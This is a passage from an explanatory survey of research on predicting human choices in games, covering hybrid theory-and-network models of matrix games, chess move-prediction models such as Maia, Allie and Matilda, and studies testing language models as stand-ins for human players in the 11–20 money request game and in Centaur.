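| Network without a theory | the whole forecast | 0.0073 | 100% |

The figure of 24% for Nash equilibrium comes from the preprint, and the published article gives 22%. Both figures overstate how well the equilibrium predicts play, because they measure only the share of variance explained, while squared error counts for half of the other models' scores. The equilibrium's squared error is nearly twice that of a coin toss, because it often gives an option a probability of 0 or 1 when people are divided. Its score is still positive because its predictions tend to rise and fall with people's choices.

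Adding steps of reasoning did not improve the simple theories' predictions. With noise and risk aversion, level-1 reached 82%, while levels 2 and 3 both reached 79%. Allowing players to misjudge other people's noise raised level-2 from 79% to 86%. In the hybrid that reached 96%, the average precision was 9.3 for a player's own choices but 1.1 for the choices the player expected from others. Wright and Leyton-Brown found the same pattern in the older data. People may underestimate how sensibly others choose, or they may correctly expect some opponents to choose at random.

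The network without a theory is a good but imperfect upper limit. With about 39 people per problem, even a perfect forecast would have a squared error of about 0.004, by a rough calculation from the reported errors. The best hybrid removes roughly 60% of the 86% theory's error above that level, and the network without a theory removes nearly 80%.

### Noise and the complexity of a game

The hybrids improve on the fixed theories mainly because people's precision changes from game to game. To find out what it depends on, Zhu and colleagues took the precision that the 96% hybrid had estimated for each game and used a regression to predict it from features of the payoffs. The regression method, called LASSO, drops features that contribute little. The remaining features form a complexity index, which is higher when people choose less precisely:

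| Feature of the game | Weight in the index |
|---|---|
| The player's highest possible payoff minus the other player's | +0.85 |
| An equilibrium gives both players their highest payoff | −0.80 |
| How much each option's payoff varies with the other's choice | +0.40 |
| Steps of reasoning before the best response stops changing | +0.38 |
| The player's highest possible payoff | +0.30 |
| Excess dissimilarity | +0.28 |
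| Difference between the two players' payoffs when both make matching choices | −0.09 |

Excess dissimilarity measures how much a player has to trade off. In the game above, Row gains 4 by choosing A if Column picks C and loses 3 if Column picks D. The average size of these differences is 3.5, but the two options' average payoffs differ by only 0.5, so the excess is 3. Column does better with D whichever option Row picks, so Column has nothing to trade off and the excess is 0.

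The index accounts for only a third of the variation in estimated precision, and some of that third may reflect the size of the payoffs rather than the difficulty of the game. The logistic formula depends on payoff size. If we multiplied every number in the game above by ten and kept η at 1, the share of level-1 Row players choosing A would rise from 62% to 99%. Real people probably don't change that much, so a network has to lower η when payoffs are large. Several features in the index also rise when a player's own payoffs are multiplied, although the game is no harder to work out. Zhu and colleagues had expected higher maximum payoffs to go with less complexity, but in the index they go with more.

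A second experiment gives better evidence that the index is related to difficulty. Zhu and colleagues registered their plan in advance, generated 500 new games and recruited new participants, 1,008 of whom finished. After each choice, participants said how certain they were that it was their best one. In games with a higher index, people took longer (a correlation of 0.23), were less certain (0.24), and made choices that depended less on which option was worth more. The first two correlations are modest, as the index accounts for only about 5% or 6% of the differences between games in response time and certainty. Averages over about 40 people per game are noisy, which would weaken any correlation, but the index probably still misses most of what makes people hesitate over a game.

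Zhu and colleagues also used the 500 new games to test models estimated on data from the first experiment. The squared error was 0.0203 for the level-1 theory with fixed parameters and 0.0081 for the best hybrid, so the hybrid still predicted better when the games and participants were new. The test was not very demanding, because the same program generated both sets of games and both groups of participants came from the same website.

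### What a hybrid gains

The best hybrid predicts much better than the fixed theories and slightly worse than the plain network. The plain network is the better choice for someone who wants only the most accurate forecasts for games of this kind. The hybrid's advantage is that its parameters have a meaning, which researchers can test against other evidence. For example, Zhu and colleagues could use response times to test whether people hesitate in games with low estimated precision. They could not run this test with the plain network because it has no precision parameter.

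That meaning is less secure than it looks, because a hybrid can be very flexible. Consider a level-2 Row player in the game above. If the network sets Row's belief about Column's precision to zero, Row expects C half the time and prefers A. If it sets that belief to 1, Row prefers B. By also adjusting Row's own precision, the network can predict that any share of Row players, from almost 0% to almost 100%, will choose A. A good fit to Row's choices in this one game would therefore not be evidence of how people reason. The theory does limit the predictions for Column, because it never predicts that more than half of Column players will choose C. Another check on the hybrid's flexibility is that the network has to set the parameters for games it was not trained on, and it does that well.

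Zhu and colleagues conclude that variation in how noisy people's own choices are matters more than variation in how noisy they believe other people's choices to be. The level-2 hybrid reached 94% when a network set only the player's own precision and 74% when it set only the player's belief about others' noise. But the same theory reached 86% with both fixed, and a more flexible version should do at least as well if training goes well. The 74% may therefore reflect a training problem or overfitting, which makes the comparison less informative about beliefs.

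d'Eon and colleagues divided the work between theory and network differently, and their result is clearer about what the theory contributes. They asked whether a network can learn the level-0 part alone, meaning how people choose when they do not think about the other player's reasoning. An earlier system called GameNet had used a network for this purpose, but d'Eon and colleagues proved that its network could carry out strategic reasoning itself, so nobody could tell which part of the system was doing what. Their replacement, ElementaryNet, first reduces the two payoffs in each cell of the table to a single number, such as their sum or the player's own payoff. That discards too much information to work out what the other player will do and also respond to it.

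On 366 games from 12 studies, ElementaryNet alone predicted worse than a theory with two parameters. With one level of noisy strategic reasoning added, it matched GameNet. This is good evidence that people in these experiments respond to what they expect others to do, because ElementaryNet's flexibility did not make up for its inability to model such responses. Adding a second or third level made the predictions worse, possibly because the larger models overfitted.

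A hybrid can also be simple enough to understand. Fudenberg and Liang found that level-1 with risk aversion predicted the most common choice in 89% of games with random payoffs. They then used an algorithm to find 200 games in which this rule was likely to fail. In those games, people often chose an action from an equilibrium that was better for both players than any other equilibrium. Neither level-1 with risk aversion nor a rule that predicts this equilibrium action did well on all the games together, so they trained a model to predict which rule would be more accurate in each game and then used that rule. This hybrid predicted better than either rule alone.

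Theory may help most when the new situation differs from the training data. Liang describes a comparison in which black-box algorithms predicted better than economic models within one set of lottery experiments but worse when applied to another. This result may not hold for games.

Other researchers use theory to guide language-model agents, as in *General Social Agents* (2025), or search for theories automatically. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve, a tool that discovers computer programs, to find readable models of how people and language models play repeated rock-paper-scissors. They found that leading language models can play with more strategic depth than people, so a language model's moves would predict human moves poorly.

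All the theories in the 2,416-game comparison need a table of payoffs. Zhu and colleagues point out that outside the laboratory, outcomes and other people's intentions are often ambiguous. For example, a seller who does not know what a buyer can afford cannot fill in the table, and adjusting η does not supply the missing payoffs.

### Differences between games, not between people

Zhu and colleagues state that they modelled how behaviour varies across games, not across participants. Each model takes a payoff table and predicts one share for all participants. The best hybrid includes a mixture of player types, but it estimates the proportion of choices in each game that fits each level and does not track individuals across games.

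This also affects what "noise" means. Suppose half the Row players in a game choose A. They may all find the options hard to compare, or half may be confident level-1 players and half confident level-2 players. A model with a single level and a single precision would treat the split as noise in both cases. In some games with a high complexity index, people may therefore disagree with each other, though each might make the same choice again. Every participant made 20 choices, which could help separate these explanations, but averaging the choices in each game removes the information about who made them.

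## Predicting moves from records of chess games

Researchers train neural networks on recorded chess games to predict the next move directly, a method known as behaviour cloning. They use this method because nobody can write out a payoff table for a chess position. A player often has 20 or more legal moves and may not learn the result until dozens of moves later.

Chess also has ratings that measure skill precisely. A player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about 75% of the time, and some players on Lichess are 2,600 points apart. However, ratings at different speeds are not equivalent. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) notes that a Lichess player rated 1800 in rapid games is significantly weaker than one rated 1800 in blitz, where each player has only a few minutes for the whole game.

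### Why weakened engines fail

One way to imitate a weak player is to weaken a strong engine. Chess sites have long done this to provide practice opponents, usually by limiting how many moves ahead the engine looks. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested whether this limit makes an engine's moves more like a human's.

They built nine test sets from Lichess games, one for each 100-point rating range from 1100 to 1900, with about 500,000 positions in each. Both players in every game came from the same range. They removed each side's first five moves because many players memorise openings. They also removed moves made by players with less than 30 seconds left, because these might be random.

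They then tested 15 versions of Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, each limited to a different search depth. The strongest versions predicted players of almost every rating best, so the best version for predicting an 1100-rated player plays far better than that player. Every version they report, even the weakest, predicted 1900-rated players better than 1100-rated ones.

A second engine, Leela Chess Zero, learned by playing against copies of itself (self-play). McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested weaker versions from earlier in its training. These did not predict the moves of players at a particular skill level especially well either. One version matched about 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

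Their own system, Maia, uses the same kind of neural network as Leela but learned from human games. They trained nine networks, one for each rating range, on 12 million games each. The table shows which group each model predicted best.

| Model | Group it predicted best | Accuracy for that group |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 1900 | 39.1% |
| Stockfish, depth 5 | 1900 | 35.4% |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 1900 | 41.1% |
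| Leela, strongest version tested | 1900 | 46.0% |
| Maia trained on 1100-rated players | 1200 | 50.8% |
| Maia trained on 1500-rated players | 1700 | 52.2% |
| Maia trained on 1900-rated players | 1900 | 52.9% |

Each Maia network was most accurate for players near the rating it was trained on, and less accurate for players rated higher or lower. Even in the worst mismatch, the 1900 network predicted the moves of 1100-rated players with 46% accuracy, as high as the best engine result for any group. The 1100 and 1900 networks predicted the same move in 65% of positions.

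Depth limits probably fail because they produce mistakes unlike those people make. An engine that looks five moves ahead will rarely overlook a piece it can win in two moves, but beginners often do. Another way to weaken an engine is to make it choose bad moves at random. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) explains that Stockfish's built-in skill levels work like this, so even at the lowest level the engine can look far ahead and then pick a worse move from its list. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg did not test these levels, but random errors would match a particular person's errors only by chance.

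Maia also differs from engines by predicting a move without searching through possible continuations. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg added a small amount of search, its accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points. Later researchers found ways to keep search close to human play. These methods matter more when a model has to play whole games.

### One model for every rating

Maia's nine networks learned separately, so their predictions can be inconsistent. For example, the networks for 1300-rated and 1500-rated players may predict the right move, while the network for 1400-rated players predicts a blunder. A tutor could not use such predictions to decide what a learner should study next.

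Tang and colleagues replaced the nine networks with one, Maia-2, which takes both players' ratings as input. The model learns a separate list of numbers for each of 11 rating bands, and these numbers affect which features of the position most influence the prediction. Changing the rating of the player to move changed the predicted move in up to 22% of positions, while changing the opponent's rating did so in at most 6%.

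On the original Maia test positions, Maia-2's accuracy averaged 53.3% over three broad skill groups, compared with 51.4% for the best single Maia network. A version of Maia-2 trained only on Maia's data scored 52.7%, so Tang and colleagues attribute 73% of the improvement to the new design and the rest to extra data. This probably overstates the design's contribution. As they point out, Maia-2 can also learn from games between players of different ratings, which the original networks could not use, so even the limited version had more usable games.

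"Maia-2: A Unified Model for Human-AI Alignment in Chess" tests consistency by holding a position fixed and raising the player's rating one band at a time. A model's predictions for a position are monotonic if the predicted probability of the correct move rises at every step. Maia-2's predictions were monotonic in 27% of positions and Maia's in 1%.

This is a strict test, because a dip from 45.0% to 44.9% counts as a failure. Networks trained separately will often differ by that much by chance, so the 1% makes Maia look more erratic than it would seem to a user. A second test used only the most probable move. A position passed if the model predicted a worse move up to some rating and the best move at every rating above it. About 22% of positions passed for Maia-2 and 17% for Maia, a much smaller difference than in the first test.

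Neither test shows that real players improve so smoothly. Checking that would require data on many players from each band facing the same position. In some positions, better players could find the right move less often, for example if it is an obvious capture that they mistake for a trap. For this reason, Tang and colleagues designed the model to encourage consistency without enforcing it.

### What a low rating changes inside the model

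A model given a low rating could imitate a beginner by losing information about the position, or by keeping that information and choosing a bad move anyway. *Playing Dumb* tested which of these Maia-2 does, using more than a million positions where it blunders at the lowest rating and finds the best move at higher ones.

The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read 172 facts about the position from the network's internal activity, such as whether a piece is under threat. The probes' accuracy averaged about 96% and barely changed with the rating. The researchers then retrained only the network's final layer, which turns its internal activity into a choice of move. With the rating still set below 1200, the retraining raised the share of best moves from 14% to 83% in positions the layer had not been trained on.

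Maia-2 solved all of these positions at its highest rating, so the 83% does not apply to chess in general. It does show that the network still contained the information needed for a good move when it predicted a bad one. Earlier probes by Tang and colleagues had found that a broader quantity, Stockfish's overall evaluation of the position, became easier to read from the network at higher ratings. A low rating may therefore change how the network combines facts about the board without removing them.

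This limits what a tutor can learn from a simulated beginner. If Maia-2 predicts that an 1100-rated player will fail to deal with a threat, the prediction may well be right, but it does not show whether the player will overlook the threat or see it and underestimate it.

### What earlier moves add

People make plans and tend to follow them, so the earlier moves in a game can help predict the next one. Someone who has spent three moves bringing pieces towards the enemy king will probably continue the attack, even if the best move is on the other side of the board. Tang and colleagues gave Maia-2 only the current position, because a perfect player needs nothing else apart from a few details such as the right to castle.

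*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) presents Allie, a model that takes the whole game as input. Allie treats a game as a language model treats a sentence, with moves in place of words. It learned from 91 million blitz games. It also predicts how long a player will think and when they will resign. It predicted resignation in 86% of the positions where people resigned and in 0.1% of the others.

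Allie learns one set of numbers for a rating of 500 and another for 3000, and mixes them for ratings in between instead of sorting ratings into bands. A rating of 1500 is 40% of the way from 500 to 3000, so its numbers are 60% of the set for 500 plus 40% of the set for 3000. Similar ratings therefore get similar inputs, even if few games were played at one of them.

Monroe and colleagues adopted a version of this for Maia-3, but went back to using board positions as input. The model receives the current position and the seven before it. It processes the 64 squares together and learns which squares matter to each other, depending on the position. For a rook, these are often the squares along its row and column. The researchers compared Maia-3 with earlier models on Zhang and colleagues' test set of 884,049 positions from blitz games played in 2022, which excludes opening moves and moves made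 in time trouble.

| Model | Parameters | Move-matching accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Maia, using the network nearest the player's rating | 92 million in total | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | 52.0% |
| Allie | 355 million | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | 355 million | 55.9% |
| Maia-3, smallest main version | 5 million | 55.4% |
| Maia-3, largest version | 79 million | 57.1% |

Earlier positions account for only part of Maia-3's lead. When Monroe and colleagues trained the 5-million-parameter version without them, it scored 54.0%. Adding seven earlier positions raised this to 55.4%, and adding 31 gave no further improvement. The 5.1-point gap between Maia-2 and the largest Maia-3 therefore consists of 2.0 points from a different design and training data, 1.4 from earlier positions and 1.7 from model size. Some of the 2.0 points may come from a difference in speed of play, because Tang and colleagues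 describe training Maia-2 on rapid games and this test uses blitz.

Including earlier moves from the game improved predictions most for weaker players, while making the model larger helped most for stronger ones. Monroe and colleagues suggest that earlier moves carry information about the player. A 1300-rated player who has defended carelessly for ten moves may be having a bad day, or may be worse at defending than most people with that rating. The model can use this information without having seen any of the player's other games.

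Kumar S (2026), in *Otter*, reports a much larger gain from history for Otter, a small model that receives the last 20 moves and the clock. On 1.1 million positions from rapid games played in February 2025, its accuracy was 47.6% without either input, 52.9% with history and 55.2% with both. But the version without history was far weaker than Maia-2, which also uses only the current position, so history may have made up for a poor starting point. The test also included opening moves, which the other tests left out. Kumar S compares Otter's 55.2% with the 53.3% published for Maia-2, but the models were tested on different positions, so this does not establish that Otter is better.

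### Players who are short of time

The training data for the Maia models excluded moves made in time trouble. None of the models before Otter received the time remaining on the clock, so they predicted the same move for a player with three minutes left as for one with five seconds.

In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, Dziwniel and Lu (2026) measured how much clock information helps a model predict human moves. They trained two models with the Maia-3 design, each with 23 million parameters. One received both players' remaining time, the game's time limit and the time spent on recent moves, and the other received constant values instead. They tested both models on 1,485,359 positions from May 2026.

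| Time left, as a share of the starting time | With the clock | Without the clock |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | 54.8% | 54.2% |
| 20% to 50% | 59.4% | 58.6% |
| 5% to 20% | 59.6% | 58.5% |
| Less than 5% | 59.1% | 56.6% |
| **All positions** | **56.2%** | **55.5%** |

Including the clock improved prediction by only 0.7 percentage points overall, but by about 2.5 when time had almost run out. The table also shows that even the model without the clock predicted moves made in time trouble better than moves made with plenty of time. These choices were clearly not random, which weakens one reason for excluding them. They may be easier to predict because time usually runs short late in the game, when there are fewer pieces and fewer sensible moves.

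Dziwniel and Lu also trained a version with 79 million parameters, which predicted 57.88% of moves correctly, compared with 57.46% for the released Maia-3. Its score is the best current figure for players across a wide range of ratings. The test set contained 515,927 positions from blitz games played in May 2026 by players rated 1200 to 2500, after the same kind of filtering that Monroe and colleagues used. On all 1,485,359 positions, including those from very fast games and time trouble, the new version scored 56.79% and Maia-3 scored 55.45%.

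The two models were also trained on different data, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the clock. To test the clock's role, Dziwniel and Lu gave their model clock readings from random other positions. This removed 4.3 points of its 4.9-point lead when players had less than 5% of their time left. Much of this lead comes from conditions that were absent from Maia-3's training data. Under the conditions Maia-3 was trained on, the new model leads by only 0.4 points.

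### The strongest players

Accuracy also depends on the players' ratings. In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) found that the 23-million-parameter Maia-3 predicted about 62% of moves by players rated above 2500. Accuracy was 62.9% for those rated 2700 to 2800 but fell to 59.8% for those rated 2900 to 3000. Monroe and colleagues had seen a similar drop and wondered whether the very best players are harder to predict or whether a flaw in the model caused it.

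Carlson's results suggest that some of Maia-3's prediction errors come from limitations of the model. His system, Matilda, takes Maia-3's 16 most probable moves, evaluates each with Stockfish, and uses a small trained network to adjust their probabilities. In blitz games by players rated above 3000, this raised accuracy from 60.1% to 66.1%. Versions trained on the same data without Stockfish's evaluations did not show the same gain, so extra training does not explain it. The test covered only 105 players at this level, but predictions improved for 91% of them.

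This is consistent with the earlier failure of engines to predict human moves. Stockfish's top move poorly predicts what a 1500-rated player will do, and adding search to Maia made it less accurate. In Matilda, the network learns how much weight to give the engine's evaluation, and the strongest players calculate well enough for that evaluation to be informative. For players rated between 2500 and 2800, the evaluation made almost no difference.

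Data from very strong players need careful checking. Carlson found that engine accounts and accounts flagged for breaking the site's rules supplied between 76% and 98% of the positions in unfiltered samples of play rated above 3000. A model tested on such data would mostly be predicting computers' moves. Samples at ordinary club ratings contained hardly any such accounts.

### What top-move accuracy hides

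All the accuracy figures above depend only on the move to which a model gives the highest probability. They are a poor measure of how well it predicts blunders, because people blunder in different ways. Suppose 55 out of 100 players find the right move and the other 45 are split equally among nine different blunders. A perfect model would give the blunders a combined probability of 45%, but its top prediction would still be the right move, which on its own would suggest that nobody blunders in this position.

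Kumar S reports that Otter predicts too few blunders and considers this unavoidable in models that learn from human games. But Dziwniel and Lu avoided the problem by choosing each move at random with the probability their model gave it. Players with less than 5% of their time left blundered on 11.6% of moves. The model that used the clock blundered on 11.4%, and the one that didn't on 9.5%. When Dziwniel and Lu changed the first model's clock input to show plenty of time, its rate fell to 9.0% in the same positions.

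Otter's shortage of blunders may therefore come largely from looking only at the top move. A model that matches the overall blunder rate may still not blunder in the positions where people do. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained a separate network to predict whether the next move would be a blunder, defined as a move that lowers the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. The network predicted blunders better than their simpler methods did.

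Top-move accuracy also does not show whether a model is calibrated, meaning that people play a move about 30% of the time when the model gives it a probability of 30%. Siu and Istead (2026), in *UniMaia*, report a second measure, the average probability that a model gave to the move the person played. UniMaia is a chess model that takes instructions in ordinary language, and UniMaia-Aux is a version with further training on data that include clock times. On 127,852 positions from rapid games, the two measures ranked the models differently:

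| Model | Top-move accuracy | Average probability of the move played |
|---|---|---|
| Allie | 56.0% | 43.5% |
| UniMaia | 55.4% | 41.8% |
| UniMaia-Aux | 54.9% | 44.3% |

This measure is one minus the error rate discussed earlier and rewards overconfidence in the same way, so it cannot support Siu and Istead's suggestion that UniMaia-Aux is better calibrated.

Perplexity, for which lower is better, is a better measure because it comes from log loss, which rewards correct probabilities. A model that always split its probability evenly among four moves, including the one played, would have a perplexity of 4. Tang and colleagues report an average perplexity of 4.07 for Maia-2 and 4.67 for the best original Maia network. Maia-2 therefore typically gave the human move a probability of about 25%, compared with 21% for the original network.

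The same results complicate the finding that each Maia network is best near its own rating. For players rated up to 1600, the 1100 network predicted the top move more often than the 1900 network, 51.5% to 48.5%. But on a different set of positions, the 1900 network had the lower perplexity for this group, 4.44 to 5.05. The two sets may differ in other ways, so the results don't directly contradict each other. Still, the evidence for matching networks to ratings comes from top-move accuracy and may not hold for the full range of moves that players choose.

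In positions with several popular moves, even a perfect model will often fail to predict the move played, but it can still identify the plausible ones. The move played was among Otter's five most probable moves 91% of the time, and the moves of Carlson's elite players were almost always among Maia-3's top 16.

Researchers do not know how far the best models are from the highest possible accuracy. Monroe and colleagues believe that accuracy for weak and intermediate players levels off at around 50% because these players are inconsistent. They infer this from the small gains larger models bring. A new input to the models could still raise the limit, as move history and clock times did.

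A lookup table would give a more direct estimate, but the positions that enough people have faced come mainly from the opening, which most of these tests leave out. In one task, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg used positions that hundreds of people had faced and predicted whether a significant share of those people would blunder. The same positions could be used to test whether a model gives the right probability to every popular move.

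Even perfect move probabilities for a rating group would reveal little about how its members differ. A model needs each player's other games to learn these differences, and *Learning to Imitate with Less* takes this approach.

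## Predicting play with language models

Language models learn from text about almost every kind of human situation, so a researcher can describe a new game in words and get a prediction without first recording anyone playing it. A model trained only on chess, by contrast, cannot predict an offer in the ultimatum game. The accuracy of a language model's prediction depends partly on how the researcher prompts the model.

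### Ways to get a prediction

| What the researcher does | What this assumes |
|---|---|
| Has the model play the game many times | The model's choices vary in the same way as people's |
| Asks what share of people would pick each option | The model has learned how people behave and can express it as a number |
| Reads the probability the model gives to each possible answer | These probabilities match the shares of people who would give each answer |
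| Describes a person for the model to imitate (a persona) | The description covers what affects the choice, and the model has learned how |
| Puts examples of human answers in the prompt | The model generalises from the examples instead of copying them |
| Fine-tunes the model, meaning trains it further, on human choices | What it learns carries over to new people or new games |

Personas, examples and fine-tuning only prepare the model. To get a prediction, the researcher must then have it play, ask it for a forecast or read its probabilities.

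A model's own play can differ from its forecast of how people play. For example, it might split $10 evenly when it plays the ultimatum game, but correctly forecast that most people offer less. Bickley describes a *Nature* study, led by the psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar, in which models such as GPT-4 predicted the results of many social science experiments surprisingly well.

A researcher can have a model play a game many times or read the probabilities it assigns to each answer. If the answer is a single word, the two methods give about the same result, provided that the researcher leaves the model's temperature at 1. Temperature is a setting that controls how random the output is. At temperature T, the model raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 0.5 therefore squares the probabilities before rescaling, which turns a 60–40 split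 into 69–31. Lowering the temperature to get tidier answers also makes the simulated population less varied than the model's own probabilities imply. Probabilities are harder to read from models that reason before answering, because the probability of each answer depends on the reasoning that precedes it.

It is also unclear, as Liang points out, whether a model's answers represent one person or random draws from a whole population. As with theories of choice, the right way to score the answers depends on which they represent. Mei and colleagues, whose work Liang discusses, found that a random answer from the model was on average more typical of people than a random person's answer. But, as with the error rate discussed earlier, a model can score well on this measure by always giving the most common answer.

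### The 11–20 money request game

The economists Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein designed a game in which a single number suggests how many steps ahead a player is thinking. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20, and both receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more.

Asking for 20 guarantees the most money and requires no thought about the other player, so it counts as level 0. The best response to 20 is 19, which earns 39 shekels. The best response to 19 is 18, and so on down to 11, which is level 9.

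No pair of fixed choices is a Nash equilibrium, but there is an equilibrium in which players randomise. Asking for 20 always earns 20, so every other number in use must also earn 20 on average. For 19, this means that 19 + 20 × (chance that the other player asks for 20) = 20, so that chance is 5%. The same calculation gives 10% for 19, 15% for 18, 20% for 17 and 25% for 16, which leaves 25% for 15. The 108 people in the original experiment chose differently:

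| Request | Level | Equilibrium | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 5% | 6% |
| 19 | 1 | 10% | 12% |
| 18 | 2 | 15% | 30% |
| 17 | 3 | 20% | 32% |
| 16 | 4 | 25% | 6% |
| 15 | 5 | 25% | 1% |
| 11 to 14 | 6 to 9 | 0% | 13% |

The lowest numbers are weak evidence of deep reasoning, because many people who chose them were guessing.

Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024), in *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, had eight language models play the 11–20 game. They chose it because it is simple and less famous than similar games, so models were less likely to have memorised it. When asked to reproduce a game's instructions, the models succeeded 75% to 100% of the time for the better-known beauty contest, but close to 0% of the time for the 11–20 game.

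Between February and April 2024, they ran 1,000 separate sessions with each of GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3 Sonnet and four versions of Meta's Llama. The more advanced models, apart from GPT-3.5, mostly chose 19 or 20, while people typically chose 17 or 18. GPT-3.5 varied more than people and used every level. All eight distributions differed significantly from the human one, and larger models were not consistently closer to it.

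The models that asked for 19 or 20 shekels failed to imitate the human players, and they would also have earned less against them than by asking for 17. Given the human choices in the table, asking for 17 earns an average of 17 + 20 × 0.30 = 23 shekels, while asking for 19 earns 20.2.

Gao and colleagues also tested two changes to the rules. In one version, a player who asks for 20 also wins the bonus if the other asks for 11. This makes 20 a more attractive starting point, and people chose 19 more often. The choices of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did not change. In the other version, every number below 20 costs the player the same three shekels. People's choices hardly changed, and neither did those of GPT-4 and Opus, but GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet shifted markedly. GPT-4 and Opus matched people in this second version, but so would a model that gives the same answer whatever the rules.

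In their explanations, both Claude models sometimes misunderstood the game, stating that the bonus went to the player who asked for one shekel more. GPT-4 attributed its choice of 19 to a dislike of losses, but still chose 19 when lower numbers cost no more. A model's explanation of its choice is therefore poor evidence of why it made that choice.

### Attempts to make the answers more human

Gao and colleagues then tried several common ways of improving a model's answers. Telling the largest models to work step by step, or telling them that the task was important to the user's career, made very little difference. The smaller models' choices changed more, but did not become more like people's. The smallest version of Llama 2, for example, moved towards very low numbers that people rarely choose.

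Changes to the prompt that should not matter affected the answers. GPT-3.5 chose middling numbers more often with instructions in Chinese than in English, while GPT-4's choices in Chinese implied shallower reasoning. Telling GPT-3.5 to act as a human or as a rational player made its answers less varied and concentrated them on levels of reasoning that are rare among people. A researcher who tested only one wording might mistake its effect for a property of the model.

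Giving the models personas did not help either. Gao and colleagues collected answers from 143 people in the United States, along with their age, income, religion and other details, which they then gave to the models. The models' answers became neither more varied nor more human. This is unsurprising for this game, since age and income may reveal little about how many steps ahead someone thinks.

When the prompt contained three worked examples, the models mostly copied them. They chose high numbers after seeing examples of people choosing 18, 19 and 20, and low numbers after seeing examples of 11, 12 and 13. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 came closer to the human distribution when given Arad and Rubinstein's article, which reports what people chose, but the difference was still statistically significant.

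Fine-tuning produced the only exception. Gao and colleagues trained GPT-4o on the 108 human choices, together with reasons reconstructed from the article, and could no longer distinguish its answers statistically from people's. But they tested it on the same distribution they had trained it on, so a model that had only memorised the percentages would also have passed. The test could also miss fairly large errors, because with only 108 people, the 32% who chose 17 has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points. Dokyun Lee, one of the researchers, reports in *Can AI Stand in for Your Consumers?* (2026) that the fine-tuned model failed on a simple variation of the game.

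### Newer models in the same game

All eight of those models are now obsolete. An October 2025 version of *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Kader and Lee, 2024) tested three models that reason at length before answering, with 100 answers from each. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking reasoned at least as deeply as people in the 11–20 game. OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet showed little reasoning beyond level 1, and many of their answers looked like level 0 or random choice.

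The same models seemed much more sophisticated in the beauty contest, where players pick a number from 0 to 100 and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Someone who expects an average of 50 picks 33, someone who expects others to do this picks 22, and repeating this reasoning indefinitely leads to 0. People's first guesses average about 37. Kader and Lee estimated that o1-preview took 4.4 steps of this reasoning on average and Claude 4 Sonnet took 4.

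When Kader and Lee changed the target to four-thirds of the average, so that each step of reasoning leads to a higher number, the estimates fell to about 1 step for o1-preview and 0 for the other two models. They suggest that this is because in most published versions of the game each step leads to a lower number. If so, the depth measured in one familiar game is a poor guide to how a model will play another, and even less of a guide to how people will.

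These models are also out of date. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) uses newer open models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6, in a version of the 11–20 game with five players in a ring. However, its prompts include the opponents' level of sophistication, so it tests only whether a model can respond well to opponents whose level is known. Predicting people also requires inferring how sophisticated they are.

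### Centaur and far more human data

Gao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 108 choices. Marcel Binz and colleagues used about 10 million choices to train Centaur, a model they published in *Nature* in 2025. The training data, called Psych-101, describe in words what about 60,000 people did in 160 psychology experiments, including gambling, memory and learning tasks.

Binz and colleagues started with Llama 3.1, kept its 70 billion parameters fixed and trained a much smaller set of added parameters. They penalised the model only for errors in predicting participants' choices, so it did not have to learn to reproduce the instructions.

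In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people left out of its training data better than both the original Llama and the theories psychologists had developed for that kind of task. It also predicted choices better than Llama in experiments with a new cover story, a changed structure or a topic absent from the training data.

Critics have found cases where this success does not carry over. Gao and colleagues tried an early release of Centaur on the 11–20 game. Its answers varied, but their distribution differed from people's. Lee also cites *Large language models do not simulate human psychology*, in which Schröder and colleagues changed the meaning of a question by altering a few words. People's answers then diverged from the models' answers, including Centaur's.

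These failures do not contradict the original results, because the tasks differ. In Binz and colleagues' main tests, Centaur received a participant's real earlier choices before predicting the next one. If someone has pressed the left button nine times, a model can predict a tenth press from that pattern alone. The 11–20 game is played once, so the model has to predict the whole spread of choices from the rules. Centaur's results are therefore good evidence that large amounts of human data improve predictions in similar experiments, but weaker evidence that the model can replace participants in a new one.

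### Training a predictor on simulated players

A researcher can also use a language model to produce training data for a simpler model. Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Can LLMs Replace Economic Choice Prediction Labs?*, using a game about booking hotels. In each round, a travel agent sees several reviews of a hotel and shows one of them to a customer, who decides whether to book. Only the agent knows how good the hotel is, and the customer gains from booking only if it is good. The same pair plays several rounds, so the customer can learn whether the agent is honest.

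The agent was a computer program with a fixed strategy, such as always showing the most flattering review. Shapira, Madmon and colleagues had language models play the customer many times against such programs, trained a simple predictor on the models' choices, and tested it on real people's choices. With enough simulated players, it predicted people's choices more accurately than a predictor trained on data from 110 human players.

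Simulated players can be better training data than real ones, probably because a small human sample is noisy, while simulated players are easy to generate in large numbers. Suppose 60% of people would book in some situation. An estimate from 30 people is typically off by about 9 percentage points. If simulated customers book 65% of the time, an estimate from a huge number of them is off by only 5 points. The human estimate does not become more accurate on average until the sample reaches about 96 people.

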